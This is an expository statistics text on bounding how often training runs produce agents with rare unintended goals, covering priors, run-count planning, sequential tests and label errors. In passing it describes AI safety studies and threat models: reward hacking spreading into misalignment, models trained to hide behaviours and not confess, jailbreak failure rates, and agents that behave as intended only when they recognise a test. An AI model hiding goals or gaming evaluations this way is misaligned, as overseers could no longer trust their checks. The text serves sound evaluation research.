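The uniform prior gives nearly the same limit as the exact confidence bound of 9.5%. Jovanovic and Levy used this prior in 1997 to derive a Bayesian rule of three, 3/(n + 1), and extended it to 3/(n + b) for any Beta(1, b) prior with b ≥ 1. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit about a third lower and halves the posterior mean, although both priors are meant to represent a lack of information. With Beta(1, 99), the low limit comes mostly from the prior. It was already 3.0% before anyone trained an agent, and 30 runs without a case lowered it only to 2.3%.

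The mean rate is also the probability that the next run will be a case. With a uniform prior, Laplace's rule of succession gives this probability as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k cases in n runs. After one case in 512 runs, it is 2/514, or 1 in 257, about twice the observed share. After 100 clean runs, the next run has about a 1% chance of being a case, but there is only about a 50% chance that the next 100 runs will all be clean.

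Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. For someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the odds that it will rise tomorrow are about 1.8 million to one. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what makes the sun rise. Similarly, someone who understands why a recipe favours one goal may have good reason to reject the uniform prior.

All three priors in the table also assume that the recipe can produce the rare goal. Suppose someone instead gives a 50% chance that the goal is impossible under this recipe, and otherwise treats all rates as equally plausible. After 30 clean runs, they should be about 97% sure that it is impossible. The probability that the next run is a case is then about 0.1%, compared with 3.1% from the same data under the uniform prior.

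### Should the prior matter this much?

Winkler and colleagues think people should choose a realistic prior and defend it. The supposedly neutral priors are unrealistic for rare events because they give a 50% chance that the rate is above one half. For the new dye, they would give an even chance that most patients have a serious reaction. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the known risk of the old dye, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three. They also varied the strength of the prior widely while keeping its mean at 0.15%, and the limit never rose above 0.4%.

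They also argue that a high estimate isn't always a cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive on a blood test for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Applying the rule of three to the test's false-positive rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while a prior informed by medical experts gives about 5%. The rule of three understated her risk because it overestimated the false-positive rate.

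Eddings objected to representing ignorance with any probability distribution. He preferred to report the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data would be at each possible rate. After n clean runs the likelihood is (1 − p)^n, and readers can decide how low it must fall before they reject a rate. Rejecting rates whose likelihood is below one-twentieth of the maximum gives exactly the 95% bound. Eddings accepted, though, that making decisions requires realistic priors.

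Winkler replied that people usually do have to make a decision. Most readers can't easily turn a likelihood into a posterior in their heads, he argued, so researchers should choose a prior, report the result and show how it changes under other reasonable priors. He added that researchers are obliged to think hard about the prior when the sample is small.

Winkler's argument is convincing for the dye, because doctors had a long record with a similar product. It is weaker for a new training recipe, because changing a few colours in the maze turned a rare preference into a common one. A developer who wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose an optimistic prior. Reports should therefore give the count and the confidence bound first, followed by posteriors from several priors, so that readers can see how much of any reassurance comes from the runs.

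### Goals that nobody has seen yet

The rule of three applies to a goal that someone can name before the runs begin. It does not bound the combined probability of all the goals nobody has thought of. Suppose a recipe can produce 100 different strange goals, each with a probability of 0.1%. After 512 runs, about 60 of them will not have appeared. Each one's probability is far below the 0.58% bound, but the next run has about a 6% chance of producing one of them.

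The Good–Turing estimate addresses this problem. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. It estimates the probability that the next run will show a new kind of behaviour as:

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

This works because any one of the n runs can be treated as a fresh run, with the others as the runs already seen. Its kind is new if it appears in none of the others, which means it occurs exactly once in the whole batch. The share of runs whose kind appears only once therefore estimates how often a fresh run will show a kind not seen before. In the example with 100 strange goals, about 31 would appear exactly once in 512 runs, and 31/512 is about 6%, which matches the true figure.

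Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that many of their outliers were unique among the 512 white-line agents. Seven of the outliers they list might count as kinds seen once, if Agent-56 and Agent-3824 are one kind seen twice and Agent-6406 is a statistical artefact. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next agent would be strange in a new way is then 7/512, or about 1.4%.

However, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If the two agents that favoured blue lines count as one kind, and the two without a colour preference as another, only three kinds were seen once and the estimate falls to 0.6%. If any difference in an agent's 22 scores makes a new kind, nearly all 512 agents may be unique, which would bring the estimate close to 100%. The researchers identified these behaviours after looking at the scores, so there is no independent reason to prefer one classification over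 another.

A new kind of behaviour is also not necessarily a new goal, since several of the seven agents were unusual mainly because they navigated badly. If Agent-439 is the only agent whose unintended goal appeared in just one run, the estimated chance that the next run reveals another new goal is 1/512, or about 0.2%. Without Agent-439 the estimate would be zero, but like a count of zero cases, that would not prove the recipe is safe.

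## How many runs must be planned to support a claim about a rare goal?

The number of runs a team must plan depends on its aim. A researcher who wants to study an agent with the rare goal needs at least one case. A developer who wants to use a recipe needs evidence that its rate is tolerably low, and someone choosing between two recipes needs evidence about which rate is lower. If fewer than one run in a hundred produces an agent with the goal, each of these aims usually requires hundreds or thousands of runs.

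### Seeing at least one case

All n runs lack the goal with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one run in 500 learns the goal, 100 runs have only an 18% chance of producing a case. Even 500 runs have only a 63% chance. To have a chance c of seeing a case, a team must plan

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

which gives 347 runs for an even chance and 1,497 for a 95% chance. A researcher who wants two such agents, to check whether they work the same way inside, needs about 2,370 runs for a 95% chance.

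This formula's weakness is that it requires a guess at p. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the 1,497 runs have only a 26% chance of producing a case. If no case appears, the runs still support a claim, because they put the upper bound on the rate just below one in 500. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, started from the bound they wanted to establish. They wanted 95% confidence that age-estimation software for shop tills fails on fewer than 0.2% of under-age customers. The formula gave them 1,496.3 test images, which they rounded up to 1,500.

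### Showing that the rate is below a tolerance

The tolerance, ε, is the largest rate that the person relying on the recipe will accept. The error level, δ, is the largest chance they will accept of approving a recipe whose rate exceeds the tolerance. Under the simplest plan, they approve the recipe only if none of n runs learns the goal. A recipe with a rate of exactly ε passes with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a worse recipe is less likely to pass. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires:

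n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Tolerance | Runs at δ = 10% | Runs at δ = 5% | Runs at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs, while making the error level ten times stricter only doubles the number.

These minimums are enough only if no run shows the goal. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses a 299-trial plan to certify that a model reads at least 99% of long inputs without error. If every trial succeeds, the certified share is about 99.003%, and a single failure lowers it to 98.4%. Those trials are inputs to one finished model, but the same arithmetic applies to training runs.

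### Good recipes often fail a zero-case test

Suppose the tolerance is 1% and the recipe's true rate is 0.5%. The chance that 299 runs are all clean is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so the developer would fail to approve this acceptable recipe almost four times in five. Setting a stricter tolerance and increasing the number of runs to match doesn't help, because a recipe whose true rate is half the tolerance still passes a zero-case test with a probability of about √δ, which is 22% when δ is 5%. To have an 80% chance of passing the 299-run test, a recipe needs a true rate of about one in 1,340.

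Engineers call the chance of approving a bad product the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. According to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023), a 95% confidence bound usually controls the consumer's risk, while the manufacturer decides how much risk of failing the test to tolerate. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes a plan as a number of tests and a number of allowed failures, which together must keep both risks within set limits.

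Allowing a few cases gives good recipes a better chance, but takes more runs. With one case allowed, the upper bound after one case must be within the tolerance, which takes 473 runs at a tolerance of 1%. All the plans below have the same tolerance of 1% and the same error level of 5%:

| Cases allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
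|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 12 | 1,941 | nearly 100% | 82% |

Allowing one case is worth the extra 174 runs if the developer expects a rate far below the tolerance. It helps much less if the recipe's rate is half the tolerance, in which case a good chance of approval requires nearly 2,000 runs. Each additional allowed case adds roughly the same number of runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of individual trained agents, lists minimums of 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes for zero, one, two and three failures, at a 5% tolerance and 90% confidence.

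It can be reasonable to approve a recipe that has produced one agent with the unwanted goal, because a single case in a large enough batch is evidence for a low rate. A higher rate would probably have produced more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for harmful answers to 520 test prompts. One harmful answer is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. No harmful answers would be about 14 times as likely, so a clean result is better evidence for the lower rate, but not by much. Someone who would never knowingly accept a recipe that can produce the goal has a tolerance of zero, and no number of runs can show that a recipe meets it.

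### Showing that one recipe is safer than another

Giving two recipes the same zero-case test and choosing the one that passes is a poor way to compare them. If both have a true rate of 0.5%, there is a 35% chance that one passes the 299-run test and the other fails.

A better method is to compare how the cases divide between the recipes. If two recipes have the same rate and the same number of runs, each case is equally likely to have come from either, like a coin toss. Suppose recipe A has a true rate of 1% and recipe B has 0.1%. After 300 runs of each, a typical result is three cases from A and none from B. Three coin tosses all land heads one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that A is worse. Getting that probability below 5% would take at least five cases, all from A (one in 32). After 1,000 runs of each, a typical result is ten cases from A and one from B, and a fair coin would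 produce a split at least that favourable to B only about 0.6% of the time.

A standard approximation gives the number of runs for each recipe:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring B safer when the rates are equal, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 0.1%, the formula gives about 830 runs per recipe. This is an underestimate because the formula uses the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when recipe B produces so few cases. The exact coin-toss test needs a little over 900 runs per recipe for 80% power. Its power is about 84% with 1,000 runs per recipe, but only about 14% with 300.

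The number of runs needed rises quickly as the two rates get closer, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of their difference. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes about 3,700 runs of each recipe.

Studies of training methods usually compare average scores, which can take far fewer runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a language model on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would stop hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. They trained the model on the documents, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to hack. Four runs with the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents seemed to increase misalignment. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group with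 the documents, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

That is good evidence of a shift that affects most runs, but the same design would be nearly useless for a rare goal. If 10% of runs learned the goal under one recipe and 1% under the other, the most likely result of nine runs would be no cases.

A handful of runs can mislead even about average performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of a single recipe, split into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) addresses this sort of problem with a tutorial on choosing how many seeds to use when comparing average performance.

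Finding no significant difference between two recipes doesn't show that they are equally safe. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend fixing a margin in advance and testing whether the difference lies within it. They revisited an experiment with two runs per method, where the average scores were within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01. With so few runs, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of certifying the methods as equivalent. An 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

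Comparing two versions of a recipe takes far more runs when the goal is rare. Suppose a developer changes a recipe that produces the goal in 1% of runs and wants to show that the change raises this rate by at most half a percentage point. If the change has no effect on the rate, the developer needs about 4,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within that limit.

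### Stopping when the count looks good

All these numbers assume that the developer fixes the plan before the first run. Suppose a developer plans 299 runs for a tolerance of 1% and sees one case. The test has failed, so they continue to 473 runs, where one case would be acceptable. If they see a second case, they continue to 628, where two would be acceptable. Each test alone has an error level of 5%, but a recipe with a true rate of 1% now has three chances to pass. It passes at least one test about 9.3% of the time, and if the developer keeps extending the experiment, it will eventually pass by luck.

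*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls the general practice "peeking". The 5% guarantee covers a single look at a sample of fixed size, but peeking lets the researcher stop when the results look most favourable. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) makes the same point about counts. The guarantee fails whether researchers stop early because the results look good or continue because they don't.

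*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 sequences of 200 fair coin tosses, each tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gave a false positive in 16.5% of the sequences, more than three times the nominal rate of 5%.

Under a zero-case plan, a developer can reject the recipe and stop at the first case, because later runs can't change the verdict. If the true rate is 5%, the first case takes 20 runs on average to appear.

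A simple repair for early approval is to divide the error level among the looks, as Choi and colleagues recommend. Suppose a developer with a 1% tolerance wants two looks and gives each an error level of 2.5%. The developer can approve the recipe after 368 clean runs. If those runs contain exactly one case, the developer continues to 555 runs and approves the recipe if no other case appears. The chance of wrongly approving a recipe is at most 5% in total. If the true rate is 0.1%, this plan leads to approval about 90% of the time and takes about 415 runs on average. The fixed 473-run plan leads to approval 92% of the time.

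A sequential test allows any number of looks. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the recipe's rate is 1% or more. The gambler suspects that the rate is really 0.1%. Their money changes after every run:

- After a clean run, it is multiplied by 0.999/0.990, a gain of about 0.9%.
- After a case, it is multiplied by 0.001/0.010, a loss of 90%.

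The bets are fair if the true rate is 1%, and the gambler loses on average if it is higher. A theorem about fair bets shows that in both cases the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The developer can therefore check after every run and approve the recipe as soon as the gambler has £20, with at most a 5% chance of approving a recipe whose true rate is 1% or higher.

The gambler needs 332 runs to reach £20 if there are no cases, 587 if there is one, and 842 if there are two. The 332 runs are 33 more than the fixed plan requires, because the gambler is free to look at the results at any time. A gambler who bet on a rate of exactly zero would reach £20 after 299 runs without a case but would lose everything at the first case, so that bet is equivalent to the zero-case plan.

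In the coin-toss simulation, a test of this type wrongly declared bias in 3.1% of sequences, below the 5% limit. Sequential tests also exist for comparing two success rates. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, 2025) developed one for comparing robot control programs, where each trial takes human effort. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials, and the test can stop early if it finds either program better, or finish without a conclusion. It used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. This approach suits training runs well because a team can train agents in batches and check the count after each batch.

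### The recipe-card study

The October 2026 study by Choi and colleagues, which measures how often fine-tuning fails, is the most direct application of these ideas to repeated training. Choi and colleagues want developers to publish a "recipe card" with the counts, including any discarded runs, and the upper bound. The card also lists the recipe, the minimum acceptable score (the bar), the tolerance, the error level and who chose them. If the bound is within the tolerance, the claim is "established". Otherwise it is "not established", which means that the recipe may be fine but the runs have not shown its failure rate to be low enough.

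Their survey covered the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face and 200 chosen at random from the next 4,900, and found no published failure rates. Only three models had results from more than one run, all of them in the random group. In that group, 56% of the documents listed a fixed seed, usually 42, which is the default in a popular training library. According to two documents in the survey, the published model was the best of three seeds, but readers can infer little from that about what a fourth seed would produce.

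The researchers then fine-tuned nine language models, each on four different amounts of data, to detect made-up answers to questions, which gave 36 recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times with new seeds, for 2,124 runs in total. A run failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true answers and its accuracy on made-up ones) was below 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. The tolerance and the error level were both 10%.

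The average score can be a poor guide to individual runs. Of 59 runs of RoBERTa-large on 2,000 examples, most scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below the threshold, some of them close to chance. The mean was 0.884, a score that almost no run had.

The researchers compared six rules for approving a recipe. Three rules require a score of at least 0.70, one each for the mean, the median and a cautious estimate of the mean from resampled runs (a bootstrap bound). The fourth requires the mean minus two standard deviations to reach 0.70. The fifth requires at most 10% of the observed runs to fail, and the sixth, the recipe card, requires the upper bound on the failure rate to be at most 10%. To test the rules, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's runs, applied each rule to 29 of them and counted failures in the other 30.

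| Rule | Recipes approved after 5 runs | Recipes approved after 59 runs | Approved after 59 runs although over 10% of runs failed | Approvals in the split test where over 10% of the other runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.0% |
| Median | 27 | 27 | 15 | 48.3% |
| Bootstrap bound | 25 | 27 | 15 | 45.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 16 | 11 | 0 | 4.3% |
| Observed failure share | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8.9% |
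| Recipe card | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.6% |

The rules based on averages did badly because a mean doesn't measure how often a run fails, and adding runs only makes the mean more precise. The observed failure share does measure this, but it approved 19 recipes after five runs because it treats no failures in five as a failure rate of zero. The rule with two standard deviations did well with 29 runs, but it approved more recipes from five runs than from 59 because a small sample often contains no failed runs to widen the spread.

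The zero-case formula gives a minimum of 22, 59 or 459 runs when the tolerance and error level are both 10%, both 5% or both 1%. For a 10% tolerance, the researchers recommend 22 or 59 runs, depending on the cost of training. A recipe that fails 5% of the time has only a 32% chance of an established claim with 22 runs and a 43% chance with 59. Raising the chance to 80% would take 128 runs. Because the recipe card is cautious, three recipes with three to five failures in 59 runs did not get an established claim, although they passed when judged by their observed failure share.

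An established claim also applies only to the training data used in its runs. BERT-base failed in none of its 59 runs when trained on 500 question-answering examples. The researchers then trained it on dialogue data with the same threshold and optimizer settings, but for 75 steps rather than 120, and it failed in 20 of 29 runs. On summaries, it failed in 5 of 29.

Choi and colleagues counted performance failures, not unintended goals. Labelled data makes it easy to spot a model that scores 0.50 on an ordinary test, but an agent with a rare goal would do as well on that test as any other agent. Many of the failure rates in the study are also far higher than the rates that matter for rare goals. If a goal arises in one run in 500, the recommended 59 runs have only an 11% chance of including at least one agent with that goal.

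The same statistics apply, and so does the advice to count every run, fix the number of runs in advance and start again when the data changes. Recipe cards also have the same main weakness here, since the developer who writes the card has a stake in the result and no outsider can confirm that the card includes every run.

### Fixing the definition before the runs

The number of failures counted depends on how failure is defined, and someone who has already seen the results can choose a definition that suits them. In the recipe-card study, RoBERTa-base with 500 examples failed in none of 59 runs with a bar of 0.50, in 24 with a bar of 0.55 and in 46 with a bar of 0.70. A developer who picked the bar afterwards could have reached almost any verdict. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that their own method, which sets the software's cut-off after the test so that it catches every under-age face,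 can make the software's reliability look better than it is.

Searching for rare behaviour, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did when they found Agent-439, causes the opposite problem because it tends to exaggerate how common the discovered behaviours are. Suppose a recipe can produce 50 different odd behaviours, each in one run out of 5,000. A batch of 512 runs would contain about five of them, most likely in one agent each. Someone searching the batch would report each of these at "1 in 512", about ten times its true rate, and would not report the other 45.

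The search is still useful because nobody would have thought to look for an agent like Agent-439 beforehand. To count such agents in a new batch, the team might define one as an agent that reaches the white gem before the yellow line in at least 80% of 1,000 unseen levels while averaging fewer than ten steps. The team should also decide in advance how to treat runs that crash or agents that never learn to navigate.

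If the true rate is 1 in 512, a team would need 1,533 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours in the simplified maze, for a 95% chance of seeing another such agent. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a team could plan 598 runs, none of which could produce such an agent. At a true rate of 1 in 512, this plan would succeed only 31% of the time.

Teams can define several goals in advance, but judging each one separately increases the chance of at least one mistake. Suppose a team defines 22 goals, one for each score, and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving the recipe on any of them. Dividing that 5% equally allows about 0.23% per goal. A zero-case plan with a 1% tolerance then takes 606 runs instead of the 299 needed for a single goal, so covering all 22 goals only about doubles the number of runs.

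Detecting that a rate is too high takes many more runs. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) describes a test of whether language models forget any of 64 facts more often than a predicted limit. With 32 runs and a correction for testing 64 facts, the test flagged a fact with a limit of 5% only if the models forgot it in at least eight runs. The test had 80% power only for facts that the models forgot at least 30% of the time.

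A single experiment can sometimes keep the search and the count separate. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which looks for simplified versions of simulated neural circuits, certifies its results on a separate set of test repetitions that played no part in the search or in the decision to stop it. A team with 512 maze agents could likewise search 256 of them for strange behaviours, write down a definition of each, and only then look at the scores of the other 256. But with only half the runs left for counting, finding no cases of a behaviour would only bound its rate at about 1.2%.

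## How do errors in labelling an agent's goal affect the rate and the choice of an agent to deploy?

The counts and bounds so far assume that every label is correct. A label usually starts as a continuous score that someone has to turn into a yes or a no. For the maze agents, the label requires a preference of at least 80% for one object and a mean episode length short enough to show competence. Studies of language models use similar cutoffs. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, had a judge model give each answer two scores from 0 to 100. An answer counted as coherent if it scored above 50 for coherence, and as misaligned if it scored at least 70 for misalignment. A competent agent that chooses between the two goals at random needs a category of its own, because counting it under either goal would distort that goal's rate.

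Luck in the test episodes causes few labelling errors if there are enough episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of a 50% preference is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. An agent whose true preference is 75% has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. With 50 episodes, that chance would be 26%.

The thresholds and the choice of test matter much more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a few agents that took 38 steps on average to reach an object when both objects were invisible, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. A competence limit of 40 steps would therefore accept agents that can't see either object. A high preference score can also be misleading. Some agents trained on a red line chose it over a blue or green line more than 80% of the time, but the researchers suspect these agents were avoiding the other line, perhaps because they perceived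 it as a wall.

Bakman and colleagues show that whether a model is labelled misaligned can depend on the test questions. They trained models on examples where a behaviour is appropriate, such as choosing farm animals by sex, and then tested whether the behaviour spread to situations where it is inappropriate. After this training, one model, Llama-3-8B, gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of questions about gender equality between people, up from 3.4% before. On a standard set of questions for detecting broad misalignment, the trained model gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time. A team that used only the standard questions would probably have labelled this model as fine, even if it had collected many more answers.

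### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Sensitivity is the share of agents with the rare goal that a test flags, and specificity is the share of agents without it that the test clears. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%. Of 10,000 agents, 20 have the goal and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,980, which is about 100 agents. The test therefore flags about 1.2% of all agents, six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged agents have the goal.

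This happens because far more agents lack the goal than have it. Missing a tenth of the real cases removes two agents from the count, while wrongly flagging a hundredth of the others adds 100. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is about 9% for this test. The flagged share is too high when the goal is rarer than that and too low when it is more common.

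Label errors can also be large when the outcome is common. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often 150 small language models failed to refuse harmful requests written to get around their safety training. The automated judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%. After auditing the judge's labels, the researchers corrected this to 27.8%.

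### Correcting the count

If f is the share of agents that the test flags on average, then

f = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers real cases and the second covers false alarms. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

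In the example, f is 1.178%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 1% leaves 0.178%, and dividing by 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.2%.

The correction recovers the true rate here because it uses the exact values. In practice, most of the flagged share is false alarms, so the corrected rate depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, and a small error in either can be larger than that difference. With 512 agents, the test would flag about six on average. There is about a 44% chance that it flags five or fewer, which would make the corrected rate negative. If it flags ten, the corrected rate is 1.1%, more than five times the true rate.

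Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, list frequent negative estimates as one of the method's two main problems. Some researchers replace these estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the flagged share falls below its classifier's false-positive rate of 3.2%, and *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* includes the same rule in its formula. Zero is a possible rate, unlike a negative number, but if many teams ran the 512-agent experiment and applied this rule, almost half would report that the goal never occurs.

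The other problem Izbicki and colleagues list is that the method treats the test's accuracy as known. If the team in the example believed the test's specificity was 99.5% when it was actually 99%, the corrected rate would be about 0.76%, nearly four times too high. Training more agents would give a more precise estimate of the flagged share, but it would not correct the error in the specificity.

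*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example from a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, because the study that measured its accuracy included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

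For a rare goal, a team therefore needs to check the test mainly on agents without the goal. Under the variance formula used by both Edwards and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the best split in the 0.2% example is about 165 agents without the goal for every agent with it. Reducing the standard error of the false-positive rate to 0.1 percentage points, still half the true rate of the goal, would take about 9,900 agents without the goal. The team would also need a better way to confirm that those agents lack the goal.

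A test for an agent's goal could vary in accuracy between recipes, so a specificity measured on one recipe may be wrong for another. A dispute about Covid-19 infection rates centred on a similar problem. Stanford researchers tested a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, and 1.5% were positive. Their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.8%. A reanalysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), gave 0.3% to 2.4%, mostly because it allowed for the possibility that the test's accuracy varied between laboratories. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) recommends including such variation in the statistical model.

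A team that knows little about its test's specificity can still get an upper bound on p. Real cases that the test catches are part of the flagged share, so p can't exceed the flagged share divided by the sensitivity. If the test flags six of 512 agents, the 95% upper bound on the flagged share is 2.3%, and with 90% sensitivity the bound on p is 2.6%. This bound is safe, but it is 13 times the true rate in this example. The same reasoning limits the false-positive rate. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, assumed that every positive result could be false and used the lowest upper bound on any county's share of positive results as the upper bound on the test's false-positive rate.

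### Confirming with a different test

A solution that takes less work is to test the flagged agents a second time. Suppose the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It flags about 16 of the 18 real cases again, but only about one of the 100 false alarms, so about 94% of the agents flagged twice have the rare goal. Together, the two tests have a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99.99%. The false-positive rate is therefore well below p, which makes the correction much more stable. The second test can take much more time and effort per agent because the team needs it for only about 118 of the 10,000 agents.

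Repeating the first test with new episodes would not have this effect. With 1,000 episodes per agent, most false alarms come from a lasting feature of the agent and would happen again. Suppose a team looking for agents that seek gems of any colour flags those that choose a white gem over a yellow line on a black background. An agent that relies only on the blue grid can't detect the yellow line, so the test flags it even if gems aren't its goal. Replacing the yellow line with a red one would repeat the mistake, because red contains no blue either. A white line would be a better second test because such an agent can detect it.

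If half of the false alarms have a cause that also triggers the second test, only about 24% of the agents flagged twice have the rare goal, instead of 94%. Medical tests can have the same problem. *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada* combined two different antibody tests. In one check of its results, it assumed that the second test would clear only half of the first test's false alarms, which raises the specificity from 99.6% to only 99.8%.

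### When the test can't detect the goal

False alarms make a rare goal look more common than it is, and missed cases can make it look absent. If a test flags none of 512 agents, the upper bound on the flagged share is 0.58%. The upper bound on p, the share of agents that have the goal, is 0.65% if the test has 90% sensitivity and 2.9% if it has 20% sensitivity. A test with zero sensitivity gives no bound on p.

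*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions, and estimated that it caught roughly a fifth of the defects. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover missed cases from a count of zero, because it gives zero if the specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise. Low sensitivity also makes the correction unstable when there are some flags, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the interval can widen sharply when this number is small. With 20% sensitivity and 99% specificity it is 0.19, which magnifies any error in the flagged share about fivefold.

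One way to measure a test's sensitivity is to deliberately train agents to have the goal and count how many the test catches. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it does not admit to when asked. How easily an automated investigator could uncover a behaviour depended heavily on the training method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and further training not to confess made auditing harder. Sensitivity measured on deliberately trained goals may therefore be a poor guide to how well a test catches goals that arise by chance.

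Some goals may go undetected by every available test. Tests would miss a maze agent that seeks gems if the team never thought of putting a gem in the maze, and they would miss an agent that can recognise a test and behaves as intended only during it. The sensitivity for such agents is zero, and longer tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The rate is then the sum of a detectable part and an undetectable part, and zero flags in 512 runs put an upper limit on only the detectable part. The results would look the same whether the undetectable part was 0% or 20%.

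### Testing only the agent that will be deployed

A developer might object that users will deal with only one agent, so the developer should test that agent thoroughly and ignore how the recipe's other runs might have turned out.

The objection would be right if the test were perfect. With an imperfect test, the same pass means different things for different recipes. Before the test, the chance that a fresh agent has the rare goal is p. Bayes' rule updates this chance after a pass:

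P(rare goal | pass) = p × (1 − sensitivity) / [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity]

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the equivalent formulas for patients. The table shows their results for a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Rate for the recipe | Chance of the rare goal after a pass | Chance of the rare goal after a flag |
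|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 99% |

A pass divides the odds that the agent has the goal by about ten, whatever they were before. Someone who ignores the recipe can't tell whether an agent that passed has a 1 in 5,000 or a 1 in 11 chance of having the goal, or whether a flag is probably a false alarm or almost conclusive. The Santa Clara study had the same problem with individual patients. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the chance that a result was correct could be almost anything, given the uncertainty about the infection rate and the test.

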